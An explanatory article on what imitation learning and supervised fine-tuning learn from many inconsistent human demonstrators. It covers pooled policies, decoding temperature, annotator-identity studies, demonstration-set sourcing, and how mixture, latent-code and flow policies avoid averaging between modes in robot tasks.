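# What imitation learns from many inconsistent human demonstrators

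## Demonstrators, demonstrations and the training objective

Imitation learning trains a machine on records of someone doing a task. A record may be a written answer, a list of chess moves or the motions of a robot arm under a person's control. Training adjusts the machine's parameters until it produces similar answers, moves or motions in similar situations. Much of the method's appeal is that nobody has to write down what makes a performance good. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that it can be simple to show a robot how to grasp an object but hard to design a numerical reward that would lead it to do so.

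The examples used in imitation learning often come from many people, who differ in skill, habits and what they think is right, though accounts of the method tend to speak of a single "expert". *What Broke & Why* (2026), a paper of practical lessons on training language models, states the usual expectation that a model that imitates a demonstrator can at best become as good as that demonstrator. With many demonstrators, this could mean as good as the best of them, the average, or whoever happened to answer a given question.

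Suppose ten writers each answer the question "Should I lend my brother money?" Five say yes, provided that both siblings sign written terms. Four say no. The tenth carelessly writes that no court will ever enforce a loan between siblings, which is false. A language model then trains on all ten replies. What should it say when the next person asks?

### How a demonstration set is made

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected demonstrations for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing them partly by a test of how well they recognised sensitive or harmful material. The demonstrations covered about 13,000 training prompts, some written by the contractors and others submitted by customers to earlier versions of the model.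 For each prompt, a contractor tried to infer what the user wanted and wrote the response the model should give, skipping the prompt if the task was very unclear. The researchers gave detailed instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. These steps push contractors towards uniformity, but differences remained. When the same contractors compared model outputs, they agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

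Usually one person answers each prompt. Ten answers to one prompt cost about as much as one answer to each of ten prompts, and most developers prefer to cover more prompts. The writers for *NorEval* (2025), a set of Norwegian tests and training examples, held a joint seminar, practised on two examples and then worked alone, each writing 25 prompts and their responses. Other writers then judged the pairs and edited them where necessary, so a single demonstration can reflect the habits of two people. Ouyang and colleagues say that only one contractor labelled most of their comparisons because of cost, and that repeated labelling would have helped to show where the contractors disagreed.

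The ten-writer case is artificial in this respect. A real training set would more likely contain the question about the brother only once, answered by one writer, and a question about lending to a friend, answered by another.

Demonstrators need not be contractors, or even people. In *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), they are the players in about a billion human chess games from the website Lichess, who were not trying to teach a machine. Because expert demonstrations are slow and expensive to collect by hand, developers now often take them from stronger language models or from earlier outputs of the model being trained, as the survey *Deep Research* (2025) describes.

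### What the training rewards

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of a language model to predict demonstrated responses token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The model starts with general knowledge of text. For each demonstration, training raises the probability that the model gives to the token the writer actually put next, given the prompt and everything the writer had put so far. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these steps:

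$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Training minimizes the cross-entropy, which is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the demonstrated tokens. If the model gives the three tokens of a reply probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the whole reply has probability 0.1. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.39, and their average is 0.77. If an update raises the third probability from 0.25 to 0.5, the average falls to 0.54. Papers often use the sum instead of the average, but the same model scores best on a fixed set of data either way.

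The loss does not measure the quality of a reply. The tenth writer's false claim about the courts is scored in the same way as the most carefully considered of the other nine replies, and the model's score improves when it assigns that claim a higher probability.

The loss also gives no credit to answers that a writer might have given but did not. At every position, the written token is the entire target and all others count as wrong, however sensible they are. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, criticise SFT for suppressing valid continuations to which the model would otherwise have assigned high probability. A model trained on single answers can still retain some variety because the same parameters serve every prompt. A "yes" to the question about the brother and a "no" to the question about the friend push overlapping predictions in opposite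 directions, and the model ends up dividing its probability between the two answers.

How far it does so depends on when training stops. Ouyang and colleagues trained on their demonstrations 16 times over, although the loss on held-out demonstrations began to worsen after the first pass. They continued because human ratings of the outputs kept improving. A deployed model may therefore have noticeably higher cross-entropy on new examples than it had earlier in training.

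The older name for this procedure in robotics is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to map situations to demonstrated actions, with no reward signal. SFT is the same method, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. Foster and colleagues note that the logarithmic loss common in behavioural cloning is also the basis of language modelling. Some robot systems use another loss, such as the squared distance between the predicted and demonstrated movements, and the choice of loss matters a good deal when demonstrators disagree.

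### The pooled policy

Every demonstrator, skilled or not, has a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action or response in each situation. For example, if a writer would advise lending on seven days out of ten and advise against it on the other three, their policy for that question gives a probability of 0.7 to advising it and 0.3 to advising against it.

Put all the demonstrators' work in one training set, and the set as a whole has a policy too. The pooled policy is the average of the individual policies, each weighted by that person's share of the data for the situation in question:

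$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i(x)\, p_i(y \mid x)$$

Here $p_i$ is the policy of demonstrator $i$, and the weights $w_i(x)$ add up to 1. Suppose one writer answers three quarters of all questions about family loans and says yes with probability 0.6, while a second answers the remaining quarter and says yes with probability 0.2. The pooled probability of yes is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5. The weights depend on $x$ because demonstrators may answer different shares of the questions on each topic. For example, the second writer might answer nearly all the questions about tax. Zhang and colleagues simplify by making the weights equal, as if a demonstrator drawn at random answered each input, and acknowledge that real data may not look like this.

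In the ten-writer case the weights are equal, and the pooled policy is 0.5 for yes with written terms, 0.4 for no and 0.1 for the careless reply. This treats each reply as a single action, as *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) does. A model that matches these three shares has a cross-entropy of 0.94 on the ten replies. A model that gives 0.8 to yes and 0.1 to each of the others has a worse score, 1.26. It does a little better on the five yes replies but much worse on the four refusals, because it gives them a low probability. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the pooled policy itself achieves the lowest possible score.

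The response a user sees depends on both the probabilities a model has learned and how a program draws from them. The main setting for drawing a response is the temperature. At temperature $T$, the program raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the shares at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. At 0.5 they become 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02, and at 0.1 they become 0.90, 0.10 and practically nothing. At zero the program always takes the top option, which is called greedy decoding, so every user who asks about a brother gets the answer yes, even though yes led the next option by only one writer in ten.

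Real language models apply the temperature to one token at a time, and this can change which answer they give. Suppose three of the five writers in favour open with "Yes" and the other two with "Lending", all four opponents open with "No", and the careless writer opens with "Courts". Greedy decoding picks the most probable first word, which is "No" at 0.4, and the model then advises against the loan, although the most common advice was to make it.

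### Four kinds of inconsistency

Whether any of these results is desirable depends on why the demonstrators differed. Sometimes one of them was wrong or not very good at the task, like the tenth writer or a weak chess player who overlooks a threat. A better-informed or more careful demonstrator would have done something else, and removing the original demonstration from the data would do no harm.

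In other cases several responses are equally good. Joshi and colleagues observe that a mathematical question can have millions of valid solutions, all written differently, and that a user needs only one. Similarly, a robot arm can often bring its hand to a given point with its joints in either of two quite separate arrangements, a standard example that Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) use in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*. Setting the joints halfway between the two arrangements may put the hand somewhere else.

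Style is a third source of difference, since demonstrators can express much the same substance in different ways. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked at cases where annotators disagreed about which of two model responses was better. In one case, the prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other 53, and the annotators disagreed over the length. They were judging finished text rather than writing demonstrations, but people who like short answers presumably also write them.

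Lastly, demonstrators can disagree about values. Another prompt in the same study asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response listed some, and the other rejected physical discipline. More facts or more practice would not necessarily resolve the disagreement between people who support different responses, and choosing between the responses means choosing whose view the model should express.

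The same answer or disagreement can fit more than one of these descriptions. A very cautious answer may reflect a preference for hedging or a conviction about harm. The writers who split five to four over the loan may disagree about what family members owe each other, or they may all think that both courses are reasonable and have each picked one.

### Why the data do not show which kind is present

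Two pools of writers can differ in whether their members disagree and still produce the same data. In the first pool of ten, five writers would always say yes, four would always say no, and one is always careless. In the second, ten interchangeable writers each say yes with probability 0.5, no with probability 0.4, and something careless with probability 0.1. If a writer drawn at random answers each new copy of the question, and the replies carry no names, the two pools produce exactly the same distribution of data, so no number of replies can show which pool they came from. Yet the first pool has a standing disagreement and one unreliable writer, while the writers in the second don't disagree and are each nearly evenly split between yes and no, and occasionally careless.

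Differences between replies are even harder to interpret in real datasets, because two replies rarely answer the same prompt and may differ for that reason. They may also differ because a demonstrator knew something that the record leaves out. For example, one writer may have pictured a brother who gambles. Datres and colleagues list such unrecorded knowledge as a possible source of differences, along with personal style and equally good choices.

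Recording who gave each answer, and asking the same person the same question again some weeks later, would help separate slips from convictions, because a slip will probably not recur and a conviction probably will. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) discuss this kind of check for annotators in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, and cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research report doing it. But someone who sincerely believes that courts ignore family loans will repeat that mistake as consistently as another person repeats a principle, and only checking the law will tell the two apart. Agreement between annotators doesn't prove quality either, because, as Harvey and colleagues stress, they may share the same flawed assumption.

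A developer who misjudges the cause will apply the wrong remedy. Filtering out the minority removes the careless reply but may also remove four honest refusals.

### What the copy can become

Trained on the ten replies, a model could end up in any of these conditions, or in a blend of them:

- It averages, and recommends something between the demonstrated answers that no writer proposed, such as lending half the sum on a handshake.
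- It mixes, saying yes with written terms to about half of those who ask, no to four in ten, and the false claim about the courts to the remaining tenth.
- It infers from the wording of the question, or from earlier text, which sort of writer would be replying, and continues as that writer.
- Its modes collapse, so that nearly every user gets a single kind of reply in a single manner, and the refusals that four writers gave all but disappear.
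- It acts as a majority vote, settling on the answer with the most support and shedding the tenth writer's error, which can make it more reliable than the people it copied.

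## How much the people in a pool differ

If replies don't identify their writers, we can't tell whether they differ because the writers hold different settled views or because each writer varies from day to day. Many research datasets include an identifier for each contributor, and researchers have used these to measure how much the work depends on who did it. Most of this research concerns labels, where annotators rate or classify existing texts, because it is cheap to have several people judge the same text. Evidence about demonstrations is scarcer and comes mainly from robotics and from papers that describe demonstration sets.

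### Traces of individual writers

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examines three language-understanding datasets written by paid online workers. For MNLI, 380 workers created 402,517 examples by reading sentences and writing new ones that followed from them, contradicted them or did neither. For OpenBookQA, 84 workers wrote 5,457 multiple-choice questions about scientific facts, and for CommonsenseQA, 132 workers wrote 11,096 questions about everyday knowledge. The workers wrote free text, as demonstrators do, but the models learned to choose the right label or answer rather than to write such text. The study is therefore partly like learning from labels and partly like learning from demonstrations.

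The five busiest writers produced about 70% of CommonsenseQA, 53% of OpenBookQA and 22% of MNLI. Two CommonsenseQA questions drawn at random therefore have at least about a one-in-ten chance of sharing a writer, the chance they would have if ten people had divided the work equally.

Geva and colleagues first added the writer's identifier to every example and fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model that is very small by current standards. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The CommonsenseQA gain could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.12), but the other two probably aren't. An identifier can help only if a writer's habits are related to the right answer. For example, one person might tend to make the correct option longer than the wrong ones.

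Next they removed the identifiers and trained the model to identify the writer from the text, choosing between the five writers with the most examples and "other". They scored it by F1, which combines how many of a writer's examples the model finds with how often it is right when it names that writer. A perfect score is 1. The scores were between 0.76 and 0.91 for the top writers of CommonsenseQA and 0.8 for the top writer of OpenBookQA, but below 0.5 for the top writers of MNLI. The model may have picked up favourite subjects or sentence patterns, but the scores can't be used to tell which.

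The last experiment tested the model on people whose work it had never seen. On OpenBookQA, Geva and colleagues held out five different groups of less prolific writers, and accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on random test sets of the same size. Results on the other two datasets were mixed, ranging from 9.5 points lower to 6.5 points higher on CommonsenseQA, where repeated runs varied widely, and from 4.6 points lower to 2.5 points higher on MNLI.

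A low score on a new writer might just mean that this writer sets hard questions. To check, the researchers moved 10% to 30% of each of the busiest writers' examples from the test set to the training set, one writer at a time, while keeping the training set the same size. Accuracy on the writer's remaining questions rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, on both OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. Those questions were no easier than before, so the model must have learned something about how the person wrote them. The same change made little difference on MNLI. Personal habits seem to matter most when a dataset is small and a few people wrote most of it.

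### Individuals and demographic groups

Developers usually describe a pool by nationality, age, gender and education. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether traits like these predict how a person labels text. The study combined five datasets in which 2,614 annotators, all in the United States, had rated the intimacy or sentiment of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails or the safety of chatbot conversations. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, to predict the rating that a particular annotator gave to a particular text. One version of the model received only the text. Others also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or an arbitrary ID number, or both.

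When the training data included other ratings by the same annotators, the demographic details improved the predictions somewhat, and the annotator's ID number improved them far more. Using both was barely better than using the number alone. For annotators who were absent from the training data, the number could not help, since the model had never seen it. The demographic details hardly helped either, although a general link between, say, age and judgements of politeness should have carried over to new people.

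Demographics probably helped with familiar annotators because they let the model identify individuals. The gains were largest for people whose combination of attributes was unique in the test data, such as the only Black man in his early forties with a graduate degree. There was no consistent gain for annotators with the most common profiles, such as white women in their fifties with a college degree. People with rare profiles may also have had experiences that shape their judgements more strongly, but Orlikowski and colleagues think this less likely, because giving the model each annotator's ID number helped even more.

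This is compatible with the many studies that find average differences between groups. Suppose a very large pool answers the question about lending to a brother, and half of its writers grew up in large families. Each writer always gives the same answer, and 60% of those from large families advise lending, compared with 40% of the others. Any decent survey would detect the 20-point gap. But guessing each writer's answer from their family background would be right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, while guessing from the writer's earlier answer would be right every time. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the answers have a variance of 0.25. The group averages are each 0.1 from the overall average, so their variance is 0.1² = 0.01, and family background accounts for 4% of the total variance.

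The ecological fallacy is treating a group's average as a fact about each of its members. The 4% is not far from real figures. Orlikowski and colleagues cite an analysis of several language datasets in which annotators' characteristics alone explained less than 10% of the variance in their labels.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) had already reached a similar result in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, with 5,002 annotators who judged whether online comments were toxic. Their model had a separate output layer for each annotator, and they tried adding a layer shared by all members of a demographic group. As a control, they randomly shuffled annotators between groups. On women's judgements, the model's average F1 (out of 100) was 62.23 without group layers, 62.25 with the real groups and 62.41 with the shuffled ones. No difference for any group was statistically significant.

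Group membership is sometimes more informative. According to the 2025 paper, Fleisig and colleagues found demographics more useful than identifiers for predicting individual ratings, and group effects seem strongest when a text is about the group, as when LGBTQ annotators rate homophobic comments. Differences in values between groups can also matter a great deal to what a model should say, even when they predict individuals poorly.

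The benefit of telling a model who the annotator is also depends on the task and on how the model is given that information. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared two methods on eight sets of labels. One pasted the annotator's identifier into the text, and the other gave each annotator a list of numbers that the model adjusted during training. On Go Emotions, where 82 annotators had classified the emotions in short texts, six models scored about 63% with the text alone, 59% to 62% with the pasted identifier, and 66% to 70% with the learned numbers. On a set of hate-speech labels by 819 annotators, the learned numbers brought no consistent gain. So one method's failure to find individual differences doesn't show that the annotators are alike.

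People who work under common instructions can have fairly similar preferences. Ouyang and colleagues divided the InstructGPT annotators into five groups and trained reward models, which predict which response a person will prefer, on four groups at a time. These models predicted the preferences of annotators in their training groups with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the left-out group with 69.6%. Shared instructions may have done more to make the judgements similar than the company's screening of applicants. The company had favoured applicants who agreed with its researchers on at least about 75% of test judgements, but a separate set of workers from the same vendors, who had not taken the screening test, agreed with one another about 77% of the time, slightly more than the screened workers did.

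### Who writes demonstration sets

Nineteen of the roughly 40 InstructGPT contractors answered a voluntary survey. The largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%, and about three quarters of respondents were under 35. The 21 workers surveyed for OpenAI's earlier paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), were more likely to be white and American. Those workers gave feedback on summaries and did not write demonstrations, but the contrast shows how much one developer's pool of workers can change within two years.

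The InstructGPT demonstrations were short, which left little room for personal style. Most were written for the contractors' own prompts, and these had a median length of 18 tokens, or roughly a sentence. The median for customers' prompts was 39 tokens. The set had about 13,000 training prompts, but they weren't all independent, because Ouyang and colleagues turned some of the contractors' instructions into several training examples each, varying the sample answers included in the prompt.

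OpenAssistant was a public project with a far larger pool. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated messages in 35 languages. The full set has 161,443 messages, including 69,614 assistant replies. A small number of very active users wrote a significant share of the data, though the average was fewer than 12 messages per volunteer. The project encouraged activity with points and leaderboards, and gave more points for assistant replies than for prompts because replies took more effort.

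The volunteers were not representative of the public. Most of the messages are in English or Spanish, and Kilcher and colleagues attribute the large Spanish share to publicity from prominent people in the Spanish machine-learning community. The 270 people who answered a survey on the project's chat server were mostly men, but their education and reasons for taking part varied widely. Unusually for a demonstration set, the project collected several replies to the same prompt and asked other volunteers to rank them, so readers can compare how different people answered the same question. The project's guidelines reduced the differences somewhat by asking everyone to be polite, concise, friendly and alert to safety.

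Aya, a multilingual project, had fewer people but drew them from more places. *Aya Model* (2024) reports that 2,997 participants from 110 countries contributed to 204,000 pairs of prompts and responses in 65 languages. Some pairs were original and others were edited from existing data. *Aya Dataset* (2024) gives a lower figure, 2,007 contributors, for the wider Aya Collection, which also includes translations and examples people made by fitting existing datasets into templates.

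Headcounts like these are a poor guide to how many people influence a given response, because the weights in the pooled policy depend on the situation. When a user writes to a model in one of Aya's languages, the relevant demonstrators are mainly the people who wrote in that language. Aya had 2,997 participants across 65 languages, an average of about 46 per language. If some of them wrote much more than others, the effective number is smaller. A single prolific contributor to a less common language could determine much of the model's manner in that language.

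### Contractors' vocabulary and AI-written demonstrations

The InstructGPT survey of contractors gives little support to the popular explanation that chatbots use "delve" so often because they learned it from contractors in African countries, where the word is supposedly more common in formal English. The only African nationality in the survey is Zimbabwean, at 5%, or one person. This evidence is weak, however, because about half of the contractors did not respond and later models may have relied on other workers.

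Contractors could also have made "delve" more frequent without writing it in any demonstration. If they preferred formal-sounding responses when they compared model outputs, training on those preferences could have led the model to use the word more often. Knowing the contractors' nationality isn't enough to tell whether they had this effect. A proper test would compare the same model's vocabulary before and after each stage of training with that of the contractors' own writing.

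Some contributors may not have written their own demonstrations. Kilcher and colleagues tried to prevent volunteers from copying replies from elsewhere, but acknowledge that some may have used automated techniques to enter data. Any such entries are separate from the 8,576 messages in the set that the project lists as synthetic. If many contributors paste in answers from the same chatbot, the chatbot will in effect be the most prolific demonstrator in the pool, and the number of contributors will overstate the variety of the writing.

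### One skilled robot operator and six of mixed skill

Robotics allows a more direct test because the data are demonstrations and researchers can count how often the trained robot succeeds. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) collected two sets of demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks. For the first set, one experienced operator gave 200 demonstrations by controlling the robot remotely. For the second, six operators gave 50 each. Two were experienced, two were adequate and two were inexperienced.

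The tasks were lifting a cube, moving a can into a bin, placing a square nut on a rod, and passing a hammer from one robot arm to another. The researchers trained one policy by ordinary behavioural cloning, which chose each movement from the current situation alone, and a second with a recurrent network, which also used information from earlier moments. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded when the policies received the exact positions of the objects.

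| Task | Current situation only: one operator | Current situation only: six operators | With earlier moments: one operator | With earlier moments: six operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift cube | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Move can | 95.3 | 86.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Place nut | 78.7 | 52.7 | 84.0 | 78.0 |
| Pass hammer | 17.3 | 11.3 | 71.3 | 65.3 |

The mixed set had 100 more demonstrations but never gave a better result. The drop in success was largest for the simpler policy on the nut task, while the recurrent policy lost only about six points on each of the two harder tasks. With camera images instead of exact positions, however, the recurrent policy's success at passing the hammer fell from 72% with one operator to 42% with six. All these figures are for the best version of each policy, which the researchers found by testing repeatedly during training, so a developer who could not run such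 tests should expect lower success rates.

Mandlekar and colleagues also trained policies on operators of each skill level separately. On the nut task, the simpler policy succeeded 22.0% of the time when trained on 100 demonstrations from the two inexperienced operators, and 58.7% when trained on 100 from the two experienced ones. Adding the weaker demonstrations to the stronger ones lowered its success rate to 46.7%, but raised the recurrent policy's from 66.0% to 73.3%. The effect of the extra data can therefore depend on the learner, possibly because a recurrent policy can use the robot's recent movements to infer which kind of operator is in control.

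The comparison between one operator and six doesn't isolate the effect of disagreement, because the six were less skilled on average as well as different in how they did the tasks. Mandlekar and colleagues think that lower quality and varied strategies probably both contributed to the worse results. Separating the two would require a pool of operators who are all as good as the single expert but do the tasks differently, which the study didn't have.

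The less skilled operators may also have had more influence than their number suggests. Their demonstrations took longer, and behavioural cloning usually treats each moment of a demonstration as a separate training example. An operator who takes twice as long as another to place the nut therefore supplies twice as many examples, even though both gave 50 demonstrations.

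## Averaging: a compromise that no demonstrator made

Mixed data can harm a learner even when every demonstrator is competent. Suppose a group of drivers all avoid the same tree in the road, half by steering 30 degrees to the left and half by steering 30 degrees to the right. A model that averages these responses produces one between them that no driver gave, so it steers straight ahead and hits the tree.

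### Why squared error leads to the mean

Many robot policies output a single value for each part of a movement, such as a steering angle, and training minimises the squared distance between that value and the demonstrated one. Let $a$ be the angle that a random driver from the pool chooses in situation $x$, and let $c$ be the angle that the model outputs there. The expected loss has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(a-c)^2 \mid x] = \operatorname{Var}(a \mid x) + (\mathbb{E}[a \mid x] - c)^2$$

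The first part, the variance, measures how much the drivers differ, and no choice of $c$ can reduce it. The second part is zero when $c$ equals the conditional mean, $\mathbb{E}[a \mid x]$, the average angle drivers chose in that situation. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the model therefore outputs the mean of the pooled policy.

At the tree, the mean is 0 and the expected loss is 30² = 900. A model that steers at +30 matches half the drivers exactly but is 60 degrees away from the others, so its loss is 0.5 × 60² = 1,800, twice the loss of steering into the tree. If 60% of the drivers go right, the mean moves only to +6. If the tree blocks every angle within 10 degrees of straight ahead, a car that steers at the mean misses it only if more than two thirds of the drivers go the same way.

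Averaging does no harm when all the drivers go right but their angles vary between 28 and 32 degrees because their hands are unsteady. The mean is a good angle, and a policy that outputs it probably steers more steadily than most of the drivers. Averaging causes trouble when the good actions form separate modes with bad actions in between.

If the loss is the absolute distance instead of its square, the best single answer is the median. With 60% of drivers going right, the median is +30 and the car misses the tree. But with an even split, every angle from −30 to +30 has the same expected loss, so training doesn't push the model away from the middle. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared the two losses on a simulated task in which a robot hangs up a tool. Absolute error raised average success from 37% to 65% with one network design and from 25% to 33%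 with another, but lowered it from 59% to 55% with a third. They attribute the gains to learning the median. Absolute error did worse than squared error on three of four groups of tasks in LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks.

Predicting a range of angles doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. A common design outputs a mean and a standard deviation, which define a Gaussian, or bell curve, over the angles. The Gaussian that best fits the drivers' angles has a mean of 0 degrees and a standard deviation of 30 degrees, so its most probable angle points straight at the tree. About 26% of draws from it fall within 10 degrees of straight ahead, and another 32% turn more sharply than any driver did.

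### Mixtures and bins

The simplest remedy is to let the model output several weighted bell curves. For the tree, it can put one narrow curve at −30 and another at +30. The program that controls the car must pick one curve and steer by it, because the mean of the whole mixture is still 0.

*Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models* (2023) compared several designs on a real car. Each model made only nine passes, three at each of three places where the car could be drawn towards a side road. The ordinary regression model swerved slightly towards the side road on 89% of its passes, against 33% for a mixture model and 44% for a classifier, which divides the steering range into bins and gives each bin a probability. Energy-based models can also represent several actions, but they didn't improve driving overall. According to the paper, this was because representing more than one steering option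 was useful at only a few intersections.

A mixture output also helps little when the data come from one person with consistent habits. When Mandlekar and colleagues removed it from their recurrent policy, the success rate with the single experienced operator's data fell from 84.0% to 82.0% on the nut task and from 71.3% to 69.3% on the hammer task.

Bins also have a weakness when an action has several parts. Suppose a robot arm can reach an object with its elbow up or down, and the model predicts the shoulder and elbow angles independently. Half of its draws will combine the shoulder angle of one arrangement with the elbow angle of the other. Predicting the shoulder angle first, and then the elbow angle given the shoulder angle, avoids this.

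### Latent codes

A latent code is an extra input that selects which kind of action the network produces. During training, an encoder receives the situation and the demonstrated action and compresses them into a few numbers, the code. A decoder receives the situation and the code and learns to reproduce the action. At the tree, for example, the decoder could learn to go right for positive codes and left for negative ones. After training, the program has no demonstrated action to encode, so it draws a code at random from a distribution called the prior.

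Datres and colleagues worked out how much information the code must carry. For the decoder to recover the demonstrated mode every time from $K$ equally likely modes, the code needs at least $\log K$ nats of information about the action (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Choosing left or right at the tree takes 0.69 nats, and choosing among 16 routes takes 2.77. If the designer accepts the wrong mode 10% of the time, two modes need only 0.37 nats.

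Training usually includes a penalty on codes that stray from the prior, because the decoder might otherwise have no sensible response to a randomly drawn code. The penalty has a strength, $\beta$, and before multiplication by $\beta$ it is at least as large as $I$, the information that the code carries about the action. A model that ignores the code pays no penalty and has some total loss $C$. The best available model can't have a higher loss than that, so

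$$\beta I \le C, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad I \le C/\beta.$$

Raising $\beta$ lowers the ceiling on $I$. Once the ceiling is below what the modes require, the decoder can't reliably tell them apart.

Datres and colleagues tested this on simulated navigation tasks with 1,000 demonstrations each. The policy received one picture of the scene and had to produce the whole path at once. With two routes around the obstacles, the formula rules out 90% accuracy in recovering the route if $\beta$ is above 1.25, but performance dropped at much lower values. The policy succeeded 97% of the time at $\beta = 0.01$, 90% at 0.1, 17% at 0.31 and never at 0.62. With four routes, success fell from 94% at 0.01 to zero at 0.04. The default $\beta$ in ACT, a method for training robots with latent codes, is 10, which Datres and colleagues think is likely to leave only one mode.

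A very weak penalty causes the opposite problem. At $\beta = 0.001$ the codes identified the two routes perfectly, but the success rate was only 77%, probably because many random codes fell in regions where the decoder had little training.

An older experiment shows a similar gap. Hsiao, Kuo and Sun (2019), in *Learning a Multi-Modal Policy via Imitating Demonstrations with Mixed Behaviors*, trained a simulated arm on 600 demonstrations for each of four targets. A trained policy produced the demonstrations, and none were labelled with their target. Ordinary behavioural cloning succeeded in 33% of 400 trials, mostly at one target. A policy with Gaussian codes succeeded in 77% when the codes came from successful demonstrations, but in 50% when they came from the prior. Restricting the code to four categories, which prevents a random draw from landing between them, raised success to 98%.

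### Diffusion and flow models

Diffusion and flow models start with random noise and turn it into an action over several steps. At the tree, negative noise could become a left turn and positive noise a right turn. But the network's output changes continuously with its input, so some noise between the values that give −30 and +30 must give 0. The model can make such noise rare only by switching very sharply from one side to the other.

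Suppose the steering angle changes by $L$ degrees per unit of noise until it reaches −30 or +30, and the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. About 26% of draws end within 10 degrees of the tree if $L$ is 30, about 8% if $L$ is 100, and fewer than 1% if $L$ is 1,000.

Datres and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off. Let $L$ be the largest amount by which the action can change per unit of noise, $\Delta$ the smallest distance between two modes, and $N$ the number of modes that each receive more than a share $\tau$ of the probability. The probability $B$ of an action that belongs to no mode then satisfies

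$$B \ge \frac{(N-1)\,\Delta}{2L}\;\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\tau)),$$

where the last factor is the height of the standard bell curve at the point with a fraction $\tau$ of its area to the left. More modes, wider gaps or a smoother network all raise the minimum share of invalid actions. Techniques that stabilise training by keeping the network smooth can therefore make it lose modes.

In their experiments with two or four routes, flow models switched sharply between routes and nearly always succeeded. With 16 routes, the switches were much more gradual. When the researchers moved gradually from the noise for one route to the noise for another, roughly half of the generated paths were invalid. The policies succeeded less than half the time even though they used nearly all the routes, so a policy can cover nearly every mode and still produce invalid actions.

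A policy that samples a new action at each step can also switch from one choice to another partway through. In *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), a basic diffusion policy for driving could produce both left and right turns but was sometimes inconsistent in city traffic when it had no route to follow. Many robot policies reduce this risk by predicting a short sequence of actions at a time, although some diffusion policies settle on a single direction anyway.

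The clearest physical example of averaging comes from a surgical robot that Datres and colleagues trained to grasp bowel tissue in a model abdomen. The tissue had a sensitive area with a safe place to grasp on either side, and the training set had 45 demonstrations for each side. Plain regression failed in all 20 trials, each time by going for the sensitive area. A flow policy succeeded in 19 trials and used both sides equally often. One of the latent-code policies always chose the same side and still succeeded in 17. It lost half of what the demonstrations contained, but for a patient that is much better than a grasp at the sensitive area.

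### How often robot data force a compromise

The tissue task was designed to have two modes. To find out whether ordinary datasets also have multiple modes, Datres and colleagues took states from recorded demonstrations, looked for similar states in other demonstrations, and counted the distinct clusters of actions that followed. On their navigation tasks, where the correct counts were 2, 4, 16 and 16, the method was almost exactly right. On five standard simulated robot benchmarks, most situations had only one kind of demonstrated response. The average count ranged from 1.01 to 1.23, depending on the benchmark and on whether they compared the next 10 or 30 actions.

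Regression did fairly well on these benchmarks. It succeeded on 94% of LIBERO trials, compared with 92% for a flow policy and 97% for the best policy with a latent code. On Meta-World, another set of manipulation tasks, its success rate was 58%, compared with 34% for the flow policy and 74% for the best latent-code policy.

An average near 1 can hide a few important choices. A robot may have two good options at the start of a task and only one after it has begun to move. If a small error moves it to one side, the demonstrations from that side show how to continue. A policy that chooses new actions frequently can therefore recover from a compromise that would make it fail if it had to commit to a whole path at once, as in the navigation tasks.

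Robot policies based on diffusion or flow have often beaten regression policies, and a popular explanation is that diffusion and flow can represent several modes. Pan and colleagues compared flow with regression on 28 benchmarks, using the same network designs for both. Flow beat regression by more than 5% on only a handful of tasks, mainly ones that demand great precision, such as hanging up a tool.

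They then looked for distinct modes in the flow policies' actions in three situations chosen for their ambiguity, including one where pushing a T-shaped block from the left or the right would work equally well. In each situation, repeated draws from the policy formed a single cluster. Replacing each random action with the mean of 64 draws lowered success only slightly, from 97% to 95% on the T-shaped block, from 99% to 97% on a set of kitchen tasks and from 80% to 76% on the tool. If the policy had been choosing between widely separated actions, averaging them should have lowered success much more.

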